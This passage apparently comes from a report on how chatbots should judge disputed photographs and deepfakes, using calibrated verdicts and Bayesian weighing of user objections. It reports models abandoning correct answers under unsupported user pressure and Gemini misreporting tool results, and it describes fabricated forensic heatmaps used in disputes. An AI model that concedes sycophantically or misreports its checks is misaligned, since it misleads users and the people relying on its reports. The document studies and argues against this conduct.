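The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites an experiment in which people found misinformation more credible with a doctored photograph than as text alone. Jaidka and colleagues add that, in the same line of research, written rebuttals made illustrated claims less credible but did not eliminate the added credibility from the picture.

Guo's participants believed a false headline more when they rated its image as highly realistic or as strong support for the headline. Surprising images had no such association with belief. Because the researchers did not vary realism at random, some other property of the convincing images could explain the association.

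Guo and colleagues found that realistic images did not make the corrections less effective. After reading that a headline was false, people believed it about equally little whether or not its picture had looked realistic. The setting favoured correction, because the headlines avoided politics and health, and people gave their final ratings without seeing the pictures again. In an online dispute, the picture usually remains visible above the reply.

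Video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, people watched what seemed to be secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

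The warning helped only partly. In the second experiment, 86% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who received the specific warning. In a control group that watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise, 10% did. Across the three experiments, about half of the people who were warned and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person in it guilty.

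Carter was fictional, so some participants may have judged him as they would a character in a film. A real politician's reputation might be easier or harder to restore. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. However, the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

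Labeling a video "fake" also doesn't tell people what really happened. Carter might have taken a bribe even though the video of his confession was fabricated. If a chatbot also reports what is known about the event, people can base their judgment on more than the video, although Clark and Lewandowsky did not test such a correction.

The same kind of warning can discredit a genuine video. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled a real video of Carter's confession a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the footage fell from 90% to 66%.

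## Stating an uncertain verdict

Clark and Lewandowsky gave their viewers only a label, and it misled many of them when it was false. When the evidence is mixed, a chatbot can reduce this risk by explaining the basis for its verdict. Its answer should state the claim it is judging, the verdict, the evidence and its sources, how strong that evidence is, what the chatbot did not check, and what would change the verdict.

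According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to name the evidence behind a verdict and state what is uncertain or missing, so that someone else can repeat the check. *U-Lens* (2026), which describes an interface for long chatbot answers, argues that users also need help understanding why the remaining uncertainty matters and what to do about it.

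### One photograph, three answers

Take the news agency's photograph of a burning ship, which had a 40% chance of being fake after a detector flagged it. Suppose that the chatbot has no watermark result. A good answer might read:

> I can't tell whether AI made or altered this photograph of a burning ship. A known news agency published it on its own site, linked here, which is good evidence that it is genuine. An AI detector flagged it, but that detector also flags about 13% of genuine photographs. I estimate roughly a 40% chance that the picture is fake, assuming that one in ten disputed pictures from the agency is fake. I haven't checked for a watermark, seen the original file or confirmed the port and date in the caption. The original file and the frames taken just before and after it would make the photograph much more likely to be genuine. An AI watermark would be strong evidence that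 an AI tool made or edited it.

The answer includes its assumption because the estimate depends heavily on it. If 5% of the agency's disputed pictures were fake, the estimate would be 24%, and if 20% were, it would be 60%. The verdict is more reliable than the estimate because, given the earlier assumptions about how bad each kind of error would be, "not established" is right at both of these figures and at the original one.

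In a thread on X, the chatbot could shorten this to two sentences: "It's not established whether this photograph is genuine, because a known agency published it but it was flagged by a detector that also flags 13% of genuine pictures. I haven't checked for a watermark or seen the original file."

An overconfident answer might read:

> This image is AI-generated. Detection software has confirmed it, and the unnatural texture of the smoke is typical of AI.

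On evidence like this, the verdict would be wrong three times in five. The answer leaves out the agency, the detector's false alarms, and the possibility that someone may have edited a genuine photograph. The remark about smoke adds little evidence, because chatbots also point to such flaws in genuine pictures. Calling the photograph "real" because a trusted agency published it would be overconfident too.

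*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) warns that a false accusation can also cast doubt on legitimate work and leave its creator to produce records proving who made it. It recommends that people be able to review and correct a detector's findings. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that in June of that year, ChatGPT told users that a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles was fake. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had shared the photograph, and people accused him of spreading a fabrication. Hany Farid's team later authenticated it.

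An evasive answer might read:

> It is hard to say whether this image is real. AI-generated images are becoming more realistic, and some users have questioned this one. I suggest consulting several trusted sources before sharing it.

All of this could apply to almost any disputed picture, and either side could quote it as support. The answer leaves out the two facts the chatbot had, that an agency published the photograph and that a detector flagged it. It treats the dispute itself as a reason for doubt and recommends trusted sources without naming one.

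Adding "likely" to a verdict doesn't fix these problems. Michigan Public reports that hundreds of users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Grok's replies varied, sometimes within minutes, from saying that the video "likely shows real damage" to saying that it was "likely not authentic". Both answers sounded cautious, but readers couldn't learn from either what the evidence was.

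### Three reasons for leaving a verdict open

"Not established" can describe three different situations, and the reader's best next step depends on which one it is.

| What the chatbot should say | What has happened | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot tell" | A search found too little evidence either way | An anonymous account posted the ship photograph, and nobody else seems to have pictured the fire | Look for witnesses or wait for reports |
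| "The evidence is balanced" | The chatbot found evidence on both sides, of about equal strength | The agency vouches for the photograph, but two independent detectors flag it | Find out which piece of evidence is wrong |
| "The tools I have cannot test this" | The available check could not have answered the question | The user suspects ChatGPT, but the checker reads only Google's watermarks | Use a different tool |

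A single probability doesn't show these differences. A picture may have a 50% chance of being fake because nobody has found any evidence, or because one strong piece of evidence cancels another. The evidence on the agency's photograph, at 40%, conflicts, and the watermark check has not yet been done. A result from a tool that cannot test a claim doesn't change the probability, but a reader who sees only "no watermark found" may think this suggests the picture is genuine.

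Automated systems handle these distinctions poorly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a competition on written claims in which no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research showing that large models tend to answer even when the evidence is insufficient. It also notes that an "insufficient" verdict can come from the model or from a software rule that overrides the model, and users can't tell which. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time, while three of the four models never did.

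Readers don't treat uncertain verdicts as neutral. *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking* (2021) showed 11,145 young adults hypothetical fact-checks of ten unproven claims. Participants treated claims marked "Lack of Evidence" much like false ones, but not those marked "Mixed Evidence" or "Divided Evidence". In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's unsure verdicts instead raised belief in false headlines.

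How readers interpret an uncertain verdict on a picture probably depends on which claim the chatbot says lacks evidence. "There is no evidence that this photograph is genuine" suggests a fake, while "there is no evidence that AI made this photograph" suggests a real one. Both sentences can describe the same inconclusive search. It is safer for the chatbot to name both possibilities and explain that it found nothing to decide between them.

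### Words and numbers

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans who used chatbots. Some took a confidence of 85% to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, which would make further checking seem unnecessary. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

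Participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, raised the same concern about detectors that give a probability that an image is AI-generated. To address this, the worked answer explains what the 40% counts. It also gives the chance that the picture is fake rather than the chatbot's "confidence" in a verdict, so readers don't have to work out which verdict the number refers to.

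*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may rely too heavily on a precise figure even when a model's figures are well calibrated on average. Words alone are no better, since people differ widely in what they mean by phrases such as "very confident". A rounded number with a short explanation is a reasonable compromise.

Readers given only a number or a hedge don't learn why the verdict is uncertain. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced a method that finds passages that agree or conflict and has a model explain how they affect its certainty. People rated these explanations as more helpful and informative than ones written without first finding those passages.

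The explanations did less to improve decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested them on 208 English speakers. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another read explanations of its verdict, and a third read neither.

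Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and some people found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. The percentages may also have confused people. One verdict of "False" came with 31% certainty, which would make "True" the better answer if the figure were the chance of being right. The figure was based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model's probability was spread between the two answers.

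People said they had used the documents in 68% of decisions and the certainty figure in 31%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, but in earlier studies only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A chatbot should therefore put the decisive evidence, such as an earlier copy of a photograph, in its answer as well as linking to it. It should also name the source, because participants complained that they could not fully trust documents of unknown origin.

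### Confidence, detail and belief

Hedging makes an answer less persuasive, but so can excessive certainty. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. After each judgment, they read an AI's answer and judged again. The researchers varied the answers' tone and level of detail. Hedged answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", emphatic ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and plain ones had neither.

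| Tone of the answer | Average shift towards the AI's position (points) | Judgments that moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% |

Plain and emphatic answers both moved beliefs significantly more than hedged ones, but only plain answers also made people significantly more likely to switch sides. Detailed answers, with at least two sources, facts and statistics, moved beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further than answers with one source and one fact.

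Wu and colleagues call the plain tone "medium confidence", but in that tone the AI simply stated its answer, without expressing moderate certainty. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people respond best to "I'm fairly sure". It also doesn't show that hedging is a mistake, because the AI was always right about the factual claims, so its doubts about them were never justified. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

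Participants misidentified the AI's side in almost 10% of cases, and they then usually moved away from its actual position. Tone did not significantly affect how often this happened. A chatbot can reduce such mistakes by putting the verdict in the first sentence and saying exactly what it applies to.

### When persuasion helps

These results suggest that being honest about uncertainty can make a chatbot less persuasive. People may ignore a chatbot that hedges about a fake, and hedging about a genuine video can add to the liar's dividend. But being persuasive helps only if the chatbot's verdicts are usually right.

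Suppose a plain verdict moves readers 15.6 points and a hedged one 10.6, whether or not the verdict is correct. If a chatbot judged 100 photographs like the agency's to be fake, it would be wrong about 60 of them. Plain verdicts would move readers an average of 3.1 points further from the truth, and hedged verdicts 2.1 points. If the verdicts were right 95% of the time, plain ones would move readers an average of 14 points closer to the truth, and hedged ones only 9.5.

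A chatbot should therefore state well-supported verdicts plainly. Even when a verdict is uncertain, it can state the facts behind it plainly. In the worked answer, the chatbot says without hedging who published the photograph and what the detector found, and expresses doubt only about the conclusion.

### Whether users learn which chatbots to trust

A chatbot's record can earn trust in its cautious answers only if users find out what was true and adjust their trust to match. If they do, losing one argument might hardly matter. Over millions of disputes, people should learn to trust the chatbot if about 40% of the pictures it rates as 40% likely to be fake turn out to be fake.

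Warren, Eser and colleagues tested what happens when users learn the truth about one answer. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Half of the answers were wrong. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or sources with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Others had none of these.

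Before learning the truth, people rated answers marked high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). They trusted confidence labels and source icons slightly more than percentages. Once they knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

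This partly supports the argument for caution, because the chatbot lost more trust when it was overconfident. But the difference was small, and all participants learned the truth within minutes. Each participant also judged only one screenshot, and none of the screenshots involved news or pictures.

Without that feedback, people may keep trusting an assistant that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The first four conversations established the advisor's track record, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer.

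In the first three experiments, 123, 128 and 420 American students talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The table shows how often the AI won participants over in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation. The first three rows come from the first two experiments, and the last two rows from the third.

| Participant's view of the final question | AI's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
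|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied less on an AI that had misled them, although it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. The always-wrong AI's advantage in the last row, 48% against 38%, could easily be due to chance. Even without feedback, participants in the second experiment rated the always-right AI as wrong less often than the other AIs, but this did not affect whom they believed on the final question.

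The fourth experiment had 386 adult participants, recruited online. Some acted as advisors, and all received feedback. The people being advised agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%. Trust in the AI was already high in the first conversation, so a good record could raise it only a little, but a bad record could lower it a lot.

The students had no financial reason to be accurate, and the AI argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Someone defending a political position might resist more. Even so, the experiments cast serious doubt on the idea that users will reward calibration, because disputes over pictures often end without a clear answer. Most people who tag Grok ask only once, so they never see its track record. Even someone who learns the truth about one picture can't tell whether "40%" was a good estimate, because a single outcome is compatible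 with almost any probability. None of these experiments tested an assistant that gave calibrated probabilities.

People who see many verdicts, such as developers, researchers and journalists, can judge calibration much better. They can collect all the pictures that a chatbot gave about a 40% chance of being fake and count how many were actually fake. The model's own sense of certainty isn't a reliable substitute for this count, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. Confident wording is also unreliable, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that English-language models are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty.

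Developers could publish these counts and, when someone later establishes a picture's origin, notify the people who asked about it. That would give users some of the feedback that participants needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether it would change which chatbots people trust.

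## Responding when the user disputes the verdict

Some users will reject a verdict however clearly the chatbot states it. The chatbot may then make a sycophantic concession, which means changing its verdict in response to an objection that includes no evidence. It may also wrongly keep its verdict after the user has supplied good evidence against it, as Grok did when Aymeric Caron showed where the photograph of Mariam Dawwas came from.

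### How far an objection should move a verdict

A user's objection is evidence, though often very weak evidence. The chatbot should multiply the odds that the picture is fake by the objection's likelihood ratio, as it would for a detector's flag.

People often insist that a picture is fake because they dislike what it shows, and they can dislike a genuine picture as easily as a fake one. If they are equally likely to insist in both cases, their insistence doesn't change the odds that the picture is fake. An earlier, dated copy of the same picture without the disputed detail raises those odds greatly, because such a copy should hardly ever exist if the picture is genuine.

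By this standard, a model is sycophantic when it moves further toward the user's view than the objection justifies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research that defined sycophancy this way, as a departure from Bayesian reasoning, and found that models do move too far toward users' beliefs. A model that ignores good evidence also departs from Bayesian reasoning, because it moves too little.

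An objection can be some evidence that a verdict is wrong, even when the user gives no reason. If users objected to 30% of a chatbot's wrong verdicts and 15% of its right ones, an objection would double the odds that the verdict was wrong. That would be a good reason to check the picture again, but rarely enough to justify a new verdict. Developers could measure the ratio between these two rates on disputes that someone later settled. The ratio is probably closer to 1 in political disputes, because people object to whichever verdict hurts their side.

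### Five messages about a burning ship

In the earlier example, the news agency's photograph of a burning ship had a 40% chance of being fake after a detector flagged it. Given the harm assumed for each kind of error, the chatbot should call the photograph fake only if that chance exceeds 90%, and genuine only if it is below 20%. Suppose a user who is sure the photograph is fake sends five messages. The likelihood ratios for these messages are assumptions.

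| What the user's message contains | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the picture is fake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about whether the photograph is real | – | 40% | Not established |
| Anger, and an accusation that the chatbot is protecting the agency | 1 | 40% | Not established |
| A claim to be a forensic image analyst | 1.1 | 42% | Not established |
| A screenshot of a detector's score of 97% | 1.5 | 52% | Not established |
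| A link to a copy from two years earlier, with the same ship, waves and clouds but no fire | 100 | 99% | Fake |

The angry message gives no reason to think the picture is fake, so the estimate stays at 40%. A sycophantic reply would apologise and agree that the smoke looks artificial after all. A better one might read:

> I understand why this makes you angry. If the picture is fake, a news agency has misled a lot of people. But your message doesn't give me anything new to check, so I still can't tell whether the picture is genuine. An earlier copy without the fire would convince me that someone altered the picture. The original file would be strong evidence that it's genuine.

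The claim of expertise counts for slightly more, because a real analyst may have noticed something. A ratio of 1.1 would be right if users made such a claim about 11% of fake pictures and 10% of genuine ones. The chatbot should ask what the analyst saw and where, since it can check a specific observation. It should also count the claim only once. If the user repeated it ten times and the chatbot multiplied the odds by 1.1 each time, its estimate of the probability that the picture is fake would rise from 40% to 63% without any new information.

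The screenshot is weaker evidence than it looks, because a determined user can try several detectors and post the most convenient result. In NewsGuard's test of five detectors, someone who tried them all would have found at least one flag for every heavily edited fake and for between 40% and 67% of the authentic images, depending on how far the tools' false alarms overlapped. That gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.5. The table uses the lower figure because the estimate already includes one detector's flag and because the user could have edited the screenshot. The chatbot should admit that its estimate has risen a little, but a 52% chance is still far too low for a verdict of "fake".

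The earlier copy is strong evidence that the picture is fake, if it survives checking. Suppose such a copy turns up for 20% of fakes, and a forged copy good enough to survive checking turns up for 0.2% of genuine pictures. A copy that passes is then 100 times as likely to turn up for a fake as for a genuine picture. Before relying on the copy, the chatbot should open the link, confirm the date from a source the user does not control, such as a web archive, and compare details like the shapes of the waves. If the copy passes, the chatbot should say at once that someone altered the agency's photograph and that the copy shows it.

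The user was right from the start, but nothing in the first four messages established that, so the earlier replies were not mistakes. Persistence did not change the verdict either, since sending the copy straight away would have raised the estimate from 40% to more than 98%. If the fifth message had instead contained the original file and the neighbouring frames, the estimate would have fallen from 52% to 5%, given the ratio of 1/20 assumed earlier, and the chatbot should have called the photograph genuine.

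### How often models that see images give in

Real models often change their answers substantially in response to objections that should barely affect them. In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) asked five models roughly 2,000 questions about 751 pictures, such as how many bananas a picture showed. They asked each question without a hint, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The percentages below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

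| Model | Right answers lost after a wrong hint | Wrong answers corrected after a right hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26% | 49% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 46% |

A good model should accept right hints much more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 did, while Janus-Pro followed both about equally often, so its answers depended heavily on what the user had said. Qwen-VL-Max also tended to follow both kinds of hint on picture puzzles, such as finding the number of a parking space under a car. It solved 43% without a hint, 100% with a right hint and 3% with a wrong one. The GPT-5 results may contain a copying error, because the paper lists identical accuracies with and without wrong hints in all six categories of picture.

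In that test the user's suggestion came with the question. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (*Talked Out of the Truth*, 2026) also tested objections made after the model had answered. They gave five newer models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering, questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs chosen to reveal ethnic stereotypes. When a model answered correctly, they told it that a particular wrong answer was right. They phrased this in five ways: as a flat statement, as the user's belief, with strong conviction, with a claim of authority, or with a claim that other people agreed. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

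| Model | Flat statement | Claim of authority | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 60% | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 68% | 47% | 44% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 40% | 26% | 24% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 31% | 1% | 11% |

A claim of authority that nobody can check should carry almost no weight, but such claims made four of the five models abandon between a quarter and more than half of their correct answers. Flat statements were even more effective. Users did not need to sound certain, since expressions of conviction were among the least effective.

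Grok's low rate is encouraging, but it does not show that the model weighs objections well. The users in this test were always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. The version of Grok that answered X users in 2025 and 2026 sometimes took too long to concede when users were right.

How easily the models gave in also depended on the type of question. They gave in most on the pathology images, which came with yes/no questions about fine visual detail. When the objection followed the model's own answer, Claude-Sonnet-4.6's reasoning yielded to the user on 95.7% of these questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's on 86.8% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's on 58.4%. The models gave in least on the stereotype questions. Islam and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning can gradually move away from a fine visual judgement, and that this is less likely when the choice is between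 clear categories.

None of these tests involved judging whether a picture is real or AI-made, and Rahman and colleagues excluded synthetic images altogether. A verdict that depends on the texture of smoke resembles a pathology judgement, so a user may overturn it just as easily. The model has firmer evidence to cite when the user objects if its verdict is based on a dated copy or a named photographer.

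### When the objection comes with a document

Some users attach what looks like proof that the chatbot is wrong. Medical researchers have come closest to testing this. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes/no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field.

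The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers when their instructions did not mention that the documents were synthetic. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, a model trained for medicine. Most of the changes came at the first objection, and nearly all within three turns.

The fake prescription had opposite effects on different models. When the user claimed no authority, it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.9% to 89.6%. When the user cited specialists, it lowered the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%. Ahmed and colleagues think the document may have prompted the second model to re-examine the scan.

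Models often abandoned a correct answer even after recognising that a document was worthless. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription while still giving the correct answer, but in 40% of these it later switched. Sometimes a model dismissed the prescription and switched in the same reply. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, called the diagnosis a fictional placeholder and wrote that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, yet gave the prescription's answer, "No".

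These models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The prescription was also easy to recognise as a template, and a realistic forgery might have persuaded the models more often. The result suggests that if a chatbot judging a picture says that a screenshot proves nothing, it should change its verdict only if it has another reason.

### Fabricated and misused forensic evidence

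Some users bring false technical evidence to disputes over genuine photographs. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026 for an Iranian state-affiliated outlet. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the pictures were very likely AI-generated.

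A forensic heatmap normally uses colour to mark irregular-looking parts of a picture. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these examples, said the heatmaps did not pick out any meaningful flaws. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of digital content, believed AI had generated the heatmaps themselves and pointed out that their legend made no sense.

Kouchari posted the unedited and edited versions side by side, but wrote that even raw files would not convince the accusers. Better evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. The two men worked for the same wire service, so their pictures are not fully independent, but a forger would have had to make two sets of photographs agree from different angles. If a second photographer's frames turned up in the ship dialogue, they should move the verdict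 towards "genuine".

The other case involved real forensic methods. On 9 March an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a thread attacking a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which re-saves an image with compression and maps how much each part changes. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and a screenshot adds compression patterns of its own. The account also published a "normal map", a computer graphics technique that turns the light and dark gradients of any photograph into coloured patterns. The journalist Craig Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". The thread attacking the photograph drew more than 600,000 views on X.

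When a user posts a heatmap or score, a chatbot should ask which tool and file produced it, then run the same tool on the best copy available. If it gets the same result, it can weigh that result by the tool's measured error rates. If it can't, it should treat the posted result as the user's claim, with a likelihood ratio near 1. It should not call the heatmap fake without evidence, or take a bad heatmap as a sign that the photograph is genuine, because people also make bad arguments about images that are fake.

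Being able to reproduce a result doesn't make it evidence that an image is genuine or fake. Anyone could repeat the normal map of the New York Times photograph and get the same colours, but a normal map of any other photograph would produce colours too. Colours are therefore equally likely whether the photograph is genuine or fake, which means their likelihood ratio is 1. Screenshots of other chatbots' answers need similar care, since those chatbots may have relied on the same detector or the same posts.

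People who are not journalists face the same kind of accusation. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man of 22, was raising money online to feed his family in Gaza when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Alimardani and Rigot write that the accusers pointed to garbled English embroidered on his blanket. AI images often contain garbled text, but so do mass-produced textiles sold where people treat English as decoration, so the blanket was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real. Alimardani and Rigot also quote a human rights defender from Tigray, in Ethiopia, who told the digital rights organisation De|Center in 2024 that opponents had edited pictures and videos to discredit her. A chatbot can add to this harm if it accepts a confident explanation of a visual flaw without considering how common the flaw is in genuine pictures.

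### Checking the picture again

When a user objects, a chatbot can reread the conversation or repeat its checks. Rereading is risky because the conversation now contains the objection. Islam and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier reasoning could help it return to the right answer. They took questions on which a model had abandoned its correct answer under all five kinds of pressure, restored the correct reasoning it had written beforehand, and asked for a final answer with the user's claim still visible. The models returned to the right answer in 79.2% of the mathematical cases but only 31.4% of the pathology cases. Reminding a chatbot of its reasoning may therefore do little if it judged a picture by its appearance.

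A chatbot can do much better when it re-examines the picture without the user's text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested six models on 998 cases. Half used images that contradict common sense, some of them paired with false text describing what people would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on these pairs, even though it was instructed to trust the image.

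Lai and Huang then split the task into two calls to the model. In the first, the model described the image without seeing the text. In the second, it compared that description with the text and answered. GPT-5.1's score rose to 84.2%. With the same two steps but the text visible from the start, it scored 63.7%. Splitting the task therefore accounted for much of the gain, and hiding the text added another 20.5 points.

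The procedure does not help every model. Five of the six improved, but Qwen3-Instruct fell from 77.8% to 68.0%. On 100 strange images with false text rewritten by another AI model, the procedure made GPT-5.1 more accurate and the other three models tested less accurate. Developers should therefore test it on their own chatbot first. The false text was also a neutral description, more like a wrong caption than an angry user's message.

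After a dispute, the chatbot can repeat an outside check, such as running a watermark decoder or a reverse image search. These tools receive only the picture, so the user's anger cannot change their results. The chatbot can still misreport the results, as Gemini did, which is another reason to show the tools' own output.

A developer could also keep a list of the evidence outside the conversation and let the verdict change only when the list changes. A claim of expertise would add an entry with a ratio near 1, and repeating the claim would add nothing. The list would also make it harder for the chatbot to ignore an earlier copy, because it would have to record the copy and give it a weight. None of these experiments tested such a list, and the chatbot would still have to judge the evidence sensibly.

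Warning Ahmed's models in their instructions that the documents were fake was not a reliable defence. When the user cited specialists without attaching a document, the warning reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%. But when an insistent user attached the fake prescription, the warning raised the share for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 89.4% to 99.6%. An instruction such as "users may post fabricated heatmaps" could therefore backfire too.

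A chatbot can say that it understands a user's anger without agreeing about the picture, as in the reply about the burning ship. It does not need to hide the disagreement, since the conspiracy dialogues worked about as well when participants were told to expect a debate. It should express sympathy and state the verdict in separate sentences, because "I understand, and you raise a good point" can sound like a concession even if the verdict has not changed.

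If the chatbot says what evidence would change its verdict, the user can look for that evidence instead of posting more insults. The chatbot also commits itself to a standard in advance. If it says that an earlier copy would convince it and then dismisses one without giving a reason, everyone in the thread can see the inconsistency.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published guidance that rules out sycophantic concessions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, which includes norms against sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that users can override only with explicit instructions. These defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and requiring an explicit request keeps any change in factual stance visible. Under these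 rules, a user's anger about the ship photograph gives the model no reason to change its verdict, because anger is neither evidence nor an instruction.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats honesty as almost an absolute rule. It says Claude should avoid flattery and express no more and no less confidence than it has. It also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a failure of honesty. A chatbot that retreats from a well-supported verdict to "it's hard to say" because a user is upset would fail that standard.

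The OpenAI and Anthropic documents differ more in structure than in what they require here. A user might tell a chatbot to assume that the photograph is fake and write the case against it. OpenAI's rules allow this as an explicit instruction, while Anthropic's allow it as a performance, because the user and Claude both know that Claude is not giving its own view. On X, however, other people may see the argument without the request, so the chatbot should say in its answer that it is arguing an assigned side.

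In practice, models fall short of both documents. In the test by Islam and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini abandoned 44% of its correct answers under pressure, and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 abandoned 51%. OpenAI's own figures look better. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test the company's models against the whole Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, the highest score.

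Those figures are weak evidence of how models handle disputed pictures. The conversations contained only text and covered simple, everyday requests, not users persistently pressuring a model to give in. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers and may have favoured its own. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says its production models do not yet fully follow it.

### When the chatbot was wrong

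Sometimes the user who objects is right, and the chatbot has to correct itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested who should deliver such a correction. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly AI character that made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page. The table shows averages on seven-point scales.

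| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief by about the same amount, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when Drew made the correction. Some took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty, while one person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

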